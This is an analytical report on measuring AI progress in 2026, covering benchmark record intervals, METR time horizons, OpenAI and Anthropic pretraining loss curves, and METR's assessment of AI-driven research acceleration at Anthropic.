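The first eight intervals between records, up to GPT-5.4 Pro, have a mean of 42 days and a coefficient of variation of 0.39. If records arrived at random, eight intervals would be as even as these only about 0.8% of the time. Including the two later intervals lowers the coefficient to 0.35. On the face of it, records arrived much more regularly than they would by chance.

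That regularity depends on counting two models whose gains were tiny. GPT-5 Pro scored 0.29 points more than GPT-5, but Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for its score runs from 148.88 to 152.47, so it may not have been better. The 0.45-point gain from o3-pro is similarly uncertain. Without those two models, the first eight intervals become six (16, 113, 103, 23, 56 and 28 days), and the coefficient of variation rises to 0.68. If records arrived at random, six intervals would be at least that even about a third of the time.

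The coefficient also depends on the starting date. Starting the series with o1-mini in September 2024 adds two early waits, of 96 and 104 days, and the coefficient for all 12 intervals is 0.48. A wait that has not yet ended can also affect the result. The September data cover models released up to 13 August, and none scored higher than Claude Fable 5, so at least 65 days passed without a new record. That is longer than any of the ten intervals in the table. If the wait lasted 120 days, adding it to those ten would raise the coefficient from 0.35 to 0.52.

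The intervals also give little evidence of acceleration. The first four average 47.5 days and the next four 37 days, a drop of about a fifth, but randomly ordering the same eight intervals would produce a drop at least this large 21% of the time. The next two intervals, of 49 and 47 days, were longer than the overall average.

Counting records gives a gain of 0.3 points the same weight as one of 3 points. Measuring how long the best score takes to rise by a fixed amount avoids this. Starting from Gemini 2.5 Pro, successive rises of 3 points took 129, 103, 23, 84 and 49 days. Progress looks faster on this measure, but the next rise had not come by 13 August, 112 days after the previous one. Claude Fable 5 would have ended the wait after 47 days, but it fell 0.15 points short, a gap far smaller than the uncertainty in its score.

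Companies' release schedules may explain much of the spacing between records. OpenAI set eight of the ten records after Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the table largely shows when it released its products. Two of the eight were o3-pro and GPT-5 Pro, variants of models that OpenAI had released about two months earlier. In the first eight intervals, longer waits tended to bring smaller gains, although they should have brought larger ones if improvements had built up steadily between records. The smallest gain came after the longest wait, 61 days, and the 16-day wait brought a gain of 2.43 points.

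### When the scale creates or hides a jump

Progress on METR's time horizon can look sudden because tasks that take people longer are not always harder for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks. METR's method assumes that difficulty rises by the same amount every time the human time doubles. Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine the relationship. In the simpler of their two models, the chance *p* that a system completes a task is given by

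log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* × *f*(log₂ *t*),

where *a* is the system's ability, *t* is the human time, *b* is a positive constant, and *f* converts human time into difficulty. METR's assumption makes *f* a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian used a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces, and required only that it never fall.

The fitted curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere, so a task that takes a person half an hour was, on average, only slightly harder for AI than one that takes two minutes. Extending a system's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's graph.

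Suppose, for example, that ability rises by one unit every six months, and that each doubling of the time a task takes a human adds one unit of difficulty, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it adds only 0.2. The time horizon then takes six months to grow from 1 minute to 2, less than five months to grow 15-fold from 2 minutes to 30, and another six months to reach an hour. The horizon's growth speeds up and then slows down, even though ability improves at a constant rate.

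The spline models predicted success on tasks left out of the fitting better than the straight-line version did, by all 12 of Nguyen and Fithian's accuracy measures. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons of roughly 2 to 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 era. For most individual systems, the difference was too small to be certain.

METR's published graph does not show the leap, because its method draws a straight line through the flat region. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted their rescaled estimates of ability instead of their horizons, the result nearly matched METR's graph. The graph may therefore be a better record of growth in AI ability than of the length of task a system can complete. For the same reason, the flat region is unlikely to have created the 2024 break in Epoch AI's analysis, which used METR's published horizons. The ECI shows the same break without using human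 times.

The same problem could affect the longer tasks in METR's November update. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that difficulty will keep rising steadily for tasks longer than those they analysed, which took people up to about 30 hours. If two-week tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-day tasks, the horizon will jump once models can do either, and a forecaster could mistake this for an intelligence explosion. If they are much more difficult, the horizon will appear to stall, and a forecaster could wrongly conclude that progress has ended.

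### Do the measures overstate progress on real work?

Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that benchmarks greatly exaggerate both what AI can do and how fast it is improving. He compares time horizons predicted from ECI scores with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the predicted horizons for the same models were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model in the September ECI data, the predicted horizon was 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

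Other evidence supports the claim that models do worse on real work. METR itself says that its tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and that AI agents do worse on messier tasks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two with the highest ECI scores.

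But the size of Naam's gap depends on the success rate used to define the horizon. OpenAI published its figures in *Research acceleration* (2026), two days before METR's update. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help. That suggests a 50% horizon of around two hours, about ten times the 80% figure of 12 minutes, if both figures describe similar work. A single horizon for "real work" also averages over large differences between types of task. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs trained models.

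Impossible tasks, which Naam includes in a list of critics' objections, could also shorten the 80% horizon considerably. Suppose that 15% of real assignments are impossible for an agent whatever their length, perhaps because it lacks access to a necessary file. To succeed at 80% of all tasks, it must complete 94% of the possible ones. If a model's 80% horizon is normally a fifth of its 50% horizon, as it roughly was in METR's original study, this requirement makes the 80% horizon another five times shorter. If 20% of assignments were impossible, the agent would have to complete every possible task to reach 80% overall, and if more were impossible, it could not reach 80% at all. A short 80% horizon may therefore be due as much to how a company assigns work as to the model's ability.

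The benchmark figure of 26.7 hours is also uncertain, because it is a horizon predicted from ECI scores rather than measured, and it lies in the range where METR considered its own task set unreliable. Converting ECI scores to horizons may account for part of the 133-fold ratio.

Naam's claim about growth matters more for the timing of progress. If a model's horizon were 33 times shorter on real work but still doubled every 3.6 months, the delay would be about 18 months. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's graph implied. If the difference persists, progress on benchmarks will increasingly overstate progress in actual research.

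Four months is a short period for testing this. At METR's latest rate, the horizon should have slightly more than doubled in that time, and a modest change in the mix of tasks could hide much of the increase. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier post in the same series, reported in September that the company's agents were handling increasingly complex tasks and succeeding more often. If researchers save their harder problems for better agents, the success rate at any given length rises more slowly than the agents' ability. The highest ECI score also did not rise between 9 June and at least 13 August, so part of the slow period may reflect a real pause in benchmark progress.

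The September post also described OpenAI's system as an "automated research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with a 12-minute horizon at 80% success, because completing some multi-day tasks is much easier than completing 80% of them. A company could test Naam's claim about growth more directly by giving each new model the same sample of real assignments, including ones that earlier models failed.

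## Pretraining loss at OpenAI and Anthropic

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, data that AI companies rarely release. The loss hardly improved for almost three years, then fell steeply in 2026.

### OpenAI's record

OpenAI tested every model on the same text, taken from its own code and kept out of the training data. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. By November 2026, OpenAI had a model at about 0.76. If these losses use natural logarithms, as in Raschka's explanation, GPT-3.5 was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens, compared with 2.5 for GPT-4 and 2.1 for the model at 0.76.

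Pretraining loss showed no lasting improvement for most of the time between GPT-4 and the latest models. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2, from December 2025, had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, from March 2023. GPT-4.5, a larger model from early 2025, had a lower loss, 0.876, but o3 was back at 0.902 two months later. GPT-5.5 came out more than a year after GPT-4.5 and only matched it. The loss of a released model therefore depends partly on how large a model the company is willing to run for its customers.

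Pachocki wants developers to use the loss as a common measure and to base shared safety standards on it. As Kaplan describes the proposal, each company would commit not to go below a certain loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Lorica notes that the loss has the advantage of having remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Pachocki accepted that publishing the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position.

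Pachocki connects levels of loss with particular abilities. The model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, objected that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Forecasters also had difficulty predicting GPT-3's abilities from its loss.

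According to the post, Pachocki thinks OpenAI could conceivably see an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, as soon as 2027. Lorica adds that AI would contribute to the discoveries.

### METR's sevenfold estimate

Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data, with a break in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. At the later rate, the loss falls by about 0.12 in nine months, which would have taken more than five years at the earlier rate.

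The steep line depends on at most six models, because at least seven of the 13 came out before the break (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, o1, GPT-4.5, o3 and GPT-5.2). METR left an unreleased internal model out of the fit, but that model had a lower loss than GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest public model, so leaving it out did not create the break.

The figure of seven also depends on which earlier period is used for comparison. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, so the loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in at most 15 months, a rate of at least 0.064 a year. From GPT-4 to o3, it fell by only 0.008 in 25 months, or 0.004 a year. The recent rate is about 40 times the rate from GPT-4 to o3, but at most two and a half times the rate from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. METR now gives a range of four to ten times, depending on the fit, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan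 Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

METR's two lines meet at the break, so the fit cannot separate a one-time jump from a change in slope. If half of the fall since February was a one-time drop from a new base model, the lasting rate would be about 0.078 a year, or 3.5 times the old rate instead of seven. With so few models after the break, this description could fit the data about as well as a change in slope alone.

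### Possible causes of the break

AI systems may have helped OpenAI's researchers find better training methods and data, or test them faster. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's conclusion that AI was probably responsible for most of an acceleration at Anthropic.

The dates make AI assistance a weaker explanation for the start of OpenAI's break. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, released in February 2026. If a finding takes about five months to reach a released model, the methods behind GPT-5.3 date from September 2025 or earlier. OpenAI's 100-fold increase in the share of research compute spent on AI coding came mostly after that, in the six months to July 2026. AI assistance could more easily explain the gains in later models. If it is the main cause, the loss should keep falling at the new rate or faster.

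The LessWrong user gw instead suggests that a backlog of about two years of human research reached OpenAI's models all at once in a new base model, and that OpenAI then caught up on scale by training larger models. This batching would explain both the flat years and the steep fall in loss, and research itself need not have sped up.

The loss fell from 0.91 in March 2023 to 0.76 in November 2026, an average of about 0.041 a year. If research was steady throughout, the loss should fall at roughly that rate once OpenAI has caught up. This is about twice METR's rate for the years before the break, but only a quarter of its rate since. The backlog explains the flat years better than AI assistance does, though outsiders cannot check which findings OpenAI had in reserve.

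More computing power could have had a similar effect. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the usual relationship, in which the reducible loss (the part that better training can still remove) is

*L* = *αC*^(−*β*),

where *C* is an input such as training compute and *α* and *β* are positive constants. Every tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the reducible loss, so if compute grows by the same factor each year, the yearly fall gets smaller.

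For compute alone to make the loss fall seven times as fast, the logarithm of training compute must grow at least seven times as fast. If compute had been tripling every year, it would now have to grow about 2,200-fold a year, which is impossible. But if OpenAI's compute for base models had been growing only 1.5-fold a year, 17-fold yearly growth would be enough. A company could manage that for a short time if it had been using most of its new chips for other things. GPT-4.5 is larger than GPT-4o and its loss is 0.028 lower, which is evidence that scale helps.

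OpenAI did not publish the training compute of each model, and Raschka would like to see the same chart with compute on the horizontal axis. If the loss fell no faster than before for each tenfold increase in compute, scale would explain the break. In that case, the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI can no longer enlarge its training runs so quickly. Tenobrus, whom Mowshowitz identifies as from METR, thinks more efficient use of compute is a very large part of the acceleration in AI research.

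The break could also be partly a measurement artefact. The philosopher Toby Ord has raised this concern, and Mowshowitz doubts it but considers it possible. For example, OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for the change. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so it usually cuts a text into fewer and longer tokens. Longer tokens are harder to guess, which raises the average loss per token even if the model predicts the text equally well.

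Suppose the new tokenizer produces 5% fewer tokens on OpenAI's code. A model that predicted the code exactly as well as GPT-4 would then have a loss of 0.96 instead of 0.91, so the uncorrected figures would understate the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4o by about 0.05. Correcting for this would lower METR's ratio from seven to roughly four. However, the new tokenizer cannot explain the fall in loss after February 2026, unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again.

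Another weakness is that OpenAI had only a small amount of held-out data, as it acknowledges. But OpenAI tested every model on the same text, so an unusually easy or hard sample would affect them all similarly. A change in training data would be a more serious problem. Raschka mentions the share of code in the training mix as one thing companies can still improve. If OpenAI added more code that resembled its own, the loss on this test could fall without an equal improvement on other kinds of text, and a comparison on ordinary prose would show a smaller break or none.

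The table shows how long OpenAI would take to lower its pretraining loss from 0.76 to 0.69, the middle of Pachocki's next range, if one explanation accounted for the whole break.

| Explanation | What should happen next | Months from 0.76 to 0.69 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted research | The new rate lasts or increases | About 5, or fewer |
| Backlog of human research | The rate falls to about 0.04 a year | About 20 |
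| More computing power | The rate falls when training compute grows more slowly | More than 5, unless compute growth speeds up |
| Measurement artefact | Other text shows a smaller break or none | No clear prediction |

The explanations can all be partly right. OpenAI's long flat period makes some catching up very likely, and AI assistance may have added to the gains during 2026. A single new model will not be enough to distinguish between the explanations, because a delay of a few months in one training run could make a fast rate look slow. Data on two or three more base models, including their training compute, would be much more informative.

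### Anthropic's curve

On 4 December, Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to Pachocki. Each company measures test loss on its own code, so only the slopes of the curves are comparable, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) explains.

METR compared pretraining loss at OpenAI and Anthropic in an update to its analysis. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also appears to have fallen faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear than at OpenAI. METR attributes part of this difference to the years before the break in trend, when OpenAI's loss was fairly flat and Anthropic's kept falling.

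This pattern fits the backlog explanation well. A company that regularly puts its findings into new base models has less to catch up on, so its curve should bend less. The faster fall at both companies is also some evidence that the acceleration is real, since a problem with OpenAI's test text or tokenizer would not affect Anthropic's data. It is much weaker evidence that AI was responsible, because both companies were also spending more on computing power, which could bend both curves in the same year.

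### When loss stands still and capability rises

To show how much the loss misses by leaving out reinforcement learning, Kaplan compares it with scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which also covers unreleased models. These are the figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
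| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4o and o3 came out 11 months apart. Their losses differ by only 0.002, but o3 scores 22 points higher. Judged by loss alone, OpenAI made almost no progress between them, even though it introduced reasoning models in that period. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI says that writing out reasoning before an answer does not reduce a model's perplexity.

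GPT-4.5 shows that pretraining matters too. It scored 10 points above GPT-4o but 12 points below o3, despite having the better base model. The gap at a given loss has since grown. GPT-5.5 has about the same loss as GPT-4.5, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored almost 162 on the public version of the index. The two indices differ by only about two points for o3, so the improvement over GPT-4.5 is probably well over 20 points.

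Anthropic's models followed the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses, but oaoage gives their AECI scores as 130, 133 and 140. The second gain was more than twice the first.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tested how general this is, using reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Ivanov estimated that the Epoch index rises 52% as fast among models with the same base-model loss as it does among the best open-weight models overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. The result was much the same whether Ivanov calculated the loss on code, web text or a mixture. About half of the progress in these models therefore came from something other than lower loss. Ivanov is unsure whether the same share applies to the leading companies' models.

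A limit on loss could therefore make progress more uneven. Kaplan expects companies under such a limit to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. They could also change the training mix or the format of the test to report a different loss. Lorica adds that companies could look for better training methods while they wait. If they applied them all as soon as the limit rose, the agreement would have created a new backlog.

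### Why capability indices show no break in 2026

If lower loss makes models more capable, a much faster fall in loss should speed up progress on capability indices. But in a research note on 5 December, METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich report no break in the trend in early 2026 on either the Epoch Capabilities Index or the METR Capability Index.

The opposite mismatch also occurred. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread on the forum LessWrong, argues that the index's acceleration in 2024 occurred mainly at OpenAI. The company's pretraining loss was nearly flat at the time.

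Ivanov's estimate gives a rough idea of how large the missing effect might be. Suppose that 48% of the growth in the index normally comes from falling loss and the other 52% from everything else. If the loss falls seven times as fast and nothing else changes, the index should rise at 0.52 + 0.48 × 7 = 3.9 times its old rate, which would be hard to overlook.

The expected effect is smaller if less of OpenAI's earlier progress came from pretraining, as its flat loss suggests. If only 10% came from falling loss, the index would rise at 0.90 + 0.10 × 7 = 1.6 times its old rate. Nine months of noisy scores could easily hide an increase of that size, particularly when other companies' models also set records.

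METR's note proposes another explanation, which is that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens (the tokens a model writes while it reasons and answers). A model that uses them well can check its work, try another approach or divide a problem into steps. Progress in this skill can raise benchmark scores even when the base model's loss barely changes. Both indices let models use output tokens flexibly, so models with this skill score higher on them.

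According to METR, the balance between better base models and better use of output tokens has changed over time at OpenAI. When that balance shifts, the index can rise steadily even if the loss suddenly starts falling much faster. For example, suppose the index rises by 14 points in each of two years. In the first year, lower loss adds one point and better use of output tokens adds 13. In the second, the loss falls seven times as fast, and each adds seven points.

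This explanation requires progress in one area to slow at about the same time as it speeds up in the other. That could be a coincidence, or a company could have moved researchers and chips from reinforcement learning to pretraining. METR calls the explanation a possibility, and its notes get less review than its research reports.

Evaluators could test METR's explanation by giving old and new models the same small limit on output tokens. If METR is right, scores under that limit should show a break in 2026 that the ordinary indices do not. The explanation also allows for faster progress later. In the example, if better use of output tokens went back to adding 13 points a year while the loss kept falling at its new rate, the index would rise by 20 points a year instead of 14.

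## METR's study of research speed inside Anthropic

In 2026 Anthropic let METR directly examine some of the causes of its research results, which outsiders otherwise have to guess from benchmark scores and loss curves. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, and METR published its assessment on 5 November.

### What METR saw and what it could publish

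Over the eleven weeks, METR held about fifteen interviews with staff and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI usage, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It also reviewed measures of pretraining and reinforcement learning, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model, according to a passage Mowshowitz quotes from the assessment. But METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models, as Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes.

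Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR depends on donations and does not accept payment for this kind of work. But Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

Anthropic also had the right to remove non-public information before publication. METR disclosed that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. They can examine the benchmark trend for themselves, but they mostly have to trust METR about its causes. Even the full evidence might not settle what caused the trend. METR writes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations,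 and that Anthropic's own researchers were very uncertain how to put it together.

### The estimates

METR's main published measure is the AECI, which includes models that Anthropic never released. Bot Mutiny gives these results, all relative to the rate of progress between March 2024 and October 2025:

| Estimate | Rate since October 2025 |
|---|---|
| AECI of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
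| The same, under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising |

Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times the old rate, making almost two years of progress in one. The new trend is about 29 points a year by dprkay's reading of METR's graph, which implies an old rate of about 15 points a year.

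The 95% interval reflects noise in the scores but not uncertainty about which method of analysis to use. Other reasonable methods give estimates from 1.1, which is almost no acceleration, to 2.9. METR's overall judgement rests partly on the redacted evidence and applies only to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a clear test of success.

METR offers two explanations for the drop to 1.4 when it includes other developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, in which case part of the later rise isn't real. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make the comparison misleading. A third possibility is that Anthropic was catching up. A company that starts behind can double its own pace while the best AI systems improve only somewhat faster, so 1.4 may be the more useful number for the field as a whole.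 A gain that used to take six months would take 4.3 months at that rate and 3.2 months at Anthropic's.

METR guesses that AI accounts for a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but says this estimate is substantially uncertain. At 80%, if the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI contributed 0.72 of the 0.9 increase. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025.

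The published interviews give mixed support to the 80%. METR quotes 11 researchers, and dprkay counted two who mentioned hiring, one of whom called it the biggest factor. Another researcher favoured a non-AI explanation, which Anthropic redacted. None of the 11 could observe how fast the company would have moved without AI.

Anthropic's figures on automation fit METR's view of the timing. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. AI can speed up research without leading it, for example by writing code, but the February share makes it unlikely that the acceleration began because AI took over whole projects.

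### The threshold in Anthropic's safety policy

Whether the pace of progress has doubled matters to Anthropic because its safety policy uses a doubling as a threshold. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold has two conditions. The overall rate of progress must be double, or about to become double, the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. Automated research must also be a plausible cause of the increase, as opposed to more computing power or other inputs.

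In August, Anthropic published a risk report covering the period up to 15 July. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had greatly increased research speed, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

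METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but METR thought those models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version, concluded in November that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. In a filing for its share sale that month, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

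The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2. The baselines also differ. METR's is a trend fitted over 19 months, whereas the policy's is the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If progress was faster than the trend during part of those 19 months, the policy's ratio would be lower than METR's.

### Why twice the progress needs far more than twice the labour

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace, the labour speed-up must be much more than twofold. The labour speed-up is how many times faster researchers would have to work without AI to match what they achieve with it.

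Progress comes from more training compute and from better software. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to supply all the extra progress. Let *s* be the share of progress that normally comes from software. Doubling the overall pace then requires software to improve

1 + 1/*s*

times as fast as before. If software normally supplies half of progress, the answer is 3, and if it supplies two thirds, 2.5. Cotra suggests 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it are uncertain.

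Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes a Cobb–Douglas production function with equal weight on labour and compute, so four times as much labour only doubles research output. The labour speed-up is therefore the square of the software speed-up, which gives a range of 4 to 9.

Squaring makes the result very sensitive to METR's estimate. The table applies Cotra's method to several values, assuming that half of progress normally comes from software.

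| Overall pace | Pace of software progress | Labour speed-up needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.15 times | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times |

METR would not be surprised if the overall pace were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times, so by this method the labour speed-up could be anywhere from under 3 times to 25 times.

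Cotra then accounts for improvements getting harder to find. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so a fixed speed-up would not sustain the faster progress for long. Suppose that hiring and new chips used to double research effort every year, which was just enough to keep software improving steadily. To keep software improving twice as fast, effort has to quadruple every year. If AI has to supply the extra effort through labour alone, the labour speed-up must also quadruple every year. It would start at 4, reach 8 after six months and 16 after a year. Cotra guesses that the labour speed-up needed after several months of faster progress would be about 10.

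Cotra compares a tenfold labour speed-up to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside. Ten times as many employees would achieve less, and Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much by hiring any number of people.

### Other evidence on the labour speed-up

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times from internal models, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to the calculation. This agreement supports the calculation less than it seems to, because the calculation would be compatible with many other answers and people are poor judges of how long work would have taken without AI.

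METR researcher Kwa (2026) used code output to estimate a lower bound on the speed-up. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. This does not mean they did eight times as much research, because coding is only part of research. But if the new code was as good and as concise as the old, the labour speed-up from coding agents alone was more than 2 in every economic model Kwa tried. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions.

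METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a controlled pilot experiment in which participants had eight hours of active human time to make a fine-tuning script (a program that gives a model further training) run faster. METR randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released about four months after Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is a gain over an earlier model, so the gain over working without AI should be larger. But making a script run faster is the kind of work that AI does best, because anyone can measure the result immediately.

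Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had forecast a much smaller acceleration for 2026, of 1.15 to 1.3 times. By Cotra's method, that corresponds to a labour speed-up of 1.7 to 2.6 times.

The forecast was consistent with Greenblatt's doubts about an earlier claim. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examined Anthropic's report of a fourfold productivity gain with its Mythos model. On a strict reading, the claim meant that Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI if its technical staff could instead do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Greenblatt considered this very unlikely, but wrote that believing it would radically shorten his timeline to powerful AI.

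METR's central estimate is well above Greenblatt's range, though its lower figure of 1.3 is at the top of that range. Mowshowitz was surprised that anyone found the result unexpected, because six weeks earlier Anthropic had estimated an acceleration of at least 1.5 in the document accompanying Claude Opus 5.5.

### Would the acceleration compound?

Cotra expects by default that better AI will keep raising the labour speed-up, which will bring still better AI. Cotra writes that if this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next 12 months, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

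Cotra's reasoning also shows why compounding isn't guaranteed. In the example above, a labour speed-up that quadruples every year only keeps progress at its new rate. The intervals between gains shrink only if the speed-up grows faster than that.

Tom Davidson, whose simulations of an intelligence explosion start from full automation, writes in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that METR's assessment is strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had thought, because AI is already better at the work and improving faster. He considers it only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating on a fixed supply of chips.

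Davidson divides the feedback into three links: more capable AI must add to research labour, more labour must add to total research effort, and more effort must produce more capable AI. The evidence has strengthened Davidson's belief in the first link most, since a moderate rise in index scores came with a large increase in labour. Davidson's view of the last link has changed only slightly. Some recent progress came because reinforcement learning made improvements easier to find, so a given amount of effort achieved more than Davidson had expected.

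A shortage of research compute would show up in the middle link. Davidson argues that Anthropic has already roughly doubled its pace by adding labour, which rules out the strictest views of the compute bottleneck. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, for instance, even unlimited labour could at most double research output, while Cotra's calculation requires software to improve two to three times as fast. Compute could still become a bottleneck later, particularly if some algorithms work only in larger training runs.

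All of this assumes that AI caused most of the acceleration. Three other explanations would change what to expect next.

### Reinforcement learning, a year late

Epoch AI's index shows one break for the whole industry in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Nostalgebraist looked at each company separately and attributes that break to OpenAI, which sped up, overtook its rivals and for a while set nearly all the records. Anthropic's progress did not accelerate in 2024. It became about twice as fast in late 2025, roughly the same speedup as OpenAI's earlier one, and the change is visible in public scores alone.

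Nobody credited the 2024 break to coding agents, because agents were not good enough then. So nostalgebraist asks why agents are needed to explain Anthropic's break. Growth in the industry's best scores has not sped up twice, and those scores are not rising at four times their original rate. A simpler explanation would be that each company had one break, when it began training models to reason at large scale.

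This explanation fits the start of Anthropic's acceleration well, because Claude led hardly any research in late 2025 and METR suspects non-AI causes for that period. It is also consistent with METR's confidence about training compute, since Anthropic could have moved a larger share of that compute into reinforcement learning while the total grew at its usual rate.

This explanation fits the size of the change less well. If Anthropic had merely repeated OpenAI's acceleration, its new rate should be close to the one OpenAI reached after 2024. Epoch AI puts the trend for reasoning models, which OpenAI dominated, at 14 points a year. Anthropic was already gaining about 15 points a year on the AECI before its break and has gained about 29 a year since. Nostalgebraist says Anthropic's trend was already a bit steeper than OpenAI's, but the gap between 29 and 14 is much larger than that. The comparison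 is rough because the two indices use different data.

Anthropic's pretraining loss is a second difficulty. If it really did fall faster in 2026, something besides reinforcement learning sped up, because reinforcement learning happens after pretraining.

The two accounts predict different rates of progress for 2027. Dprkay thinks reinforcement learning may already take such a large share of training compute that the share cannot double again. If the growth in that share drove the acceleration, Anthropic's progress should slow as the growth ends, but if AI assistance is driving it now, the pace should hold or rise.

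### A jump with Mythos

Anthropic's Mythos models are larger than its Opus models. Anthropic calculated that the first Mythos model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored about 5.8 points above the trend of the company's earlier models. That is roughly five months of progress at the old rate. Claude Opus 4.7, which came out later, was only about one point above the same trend. These results look like a jump caused by a bigger model.

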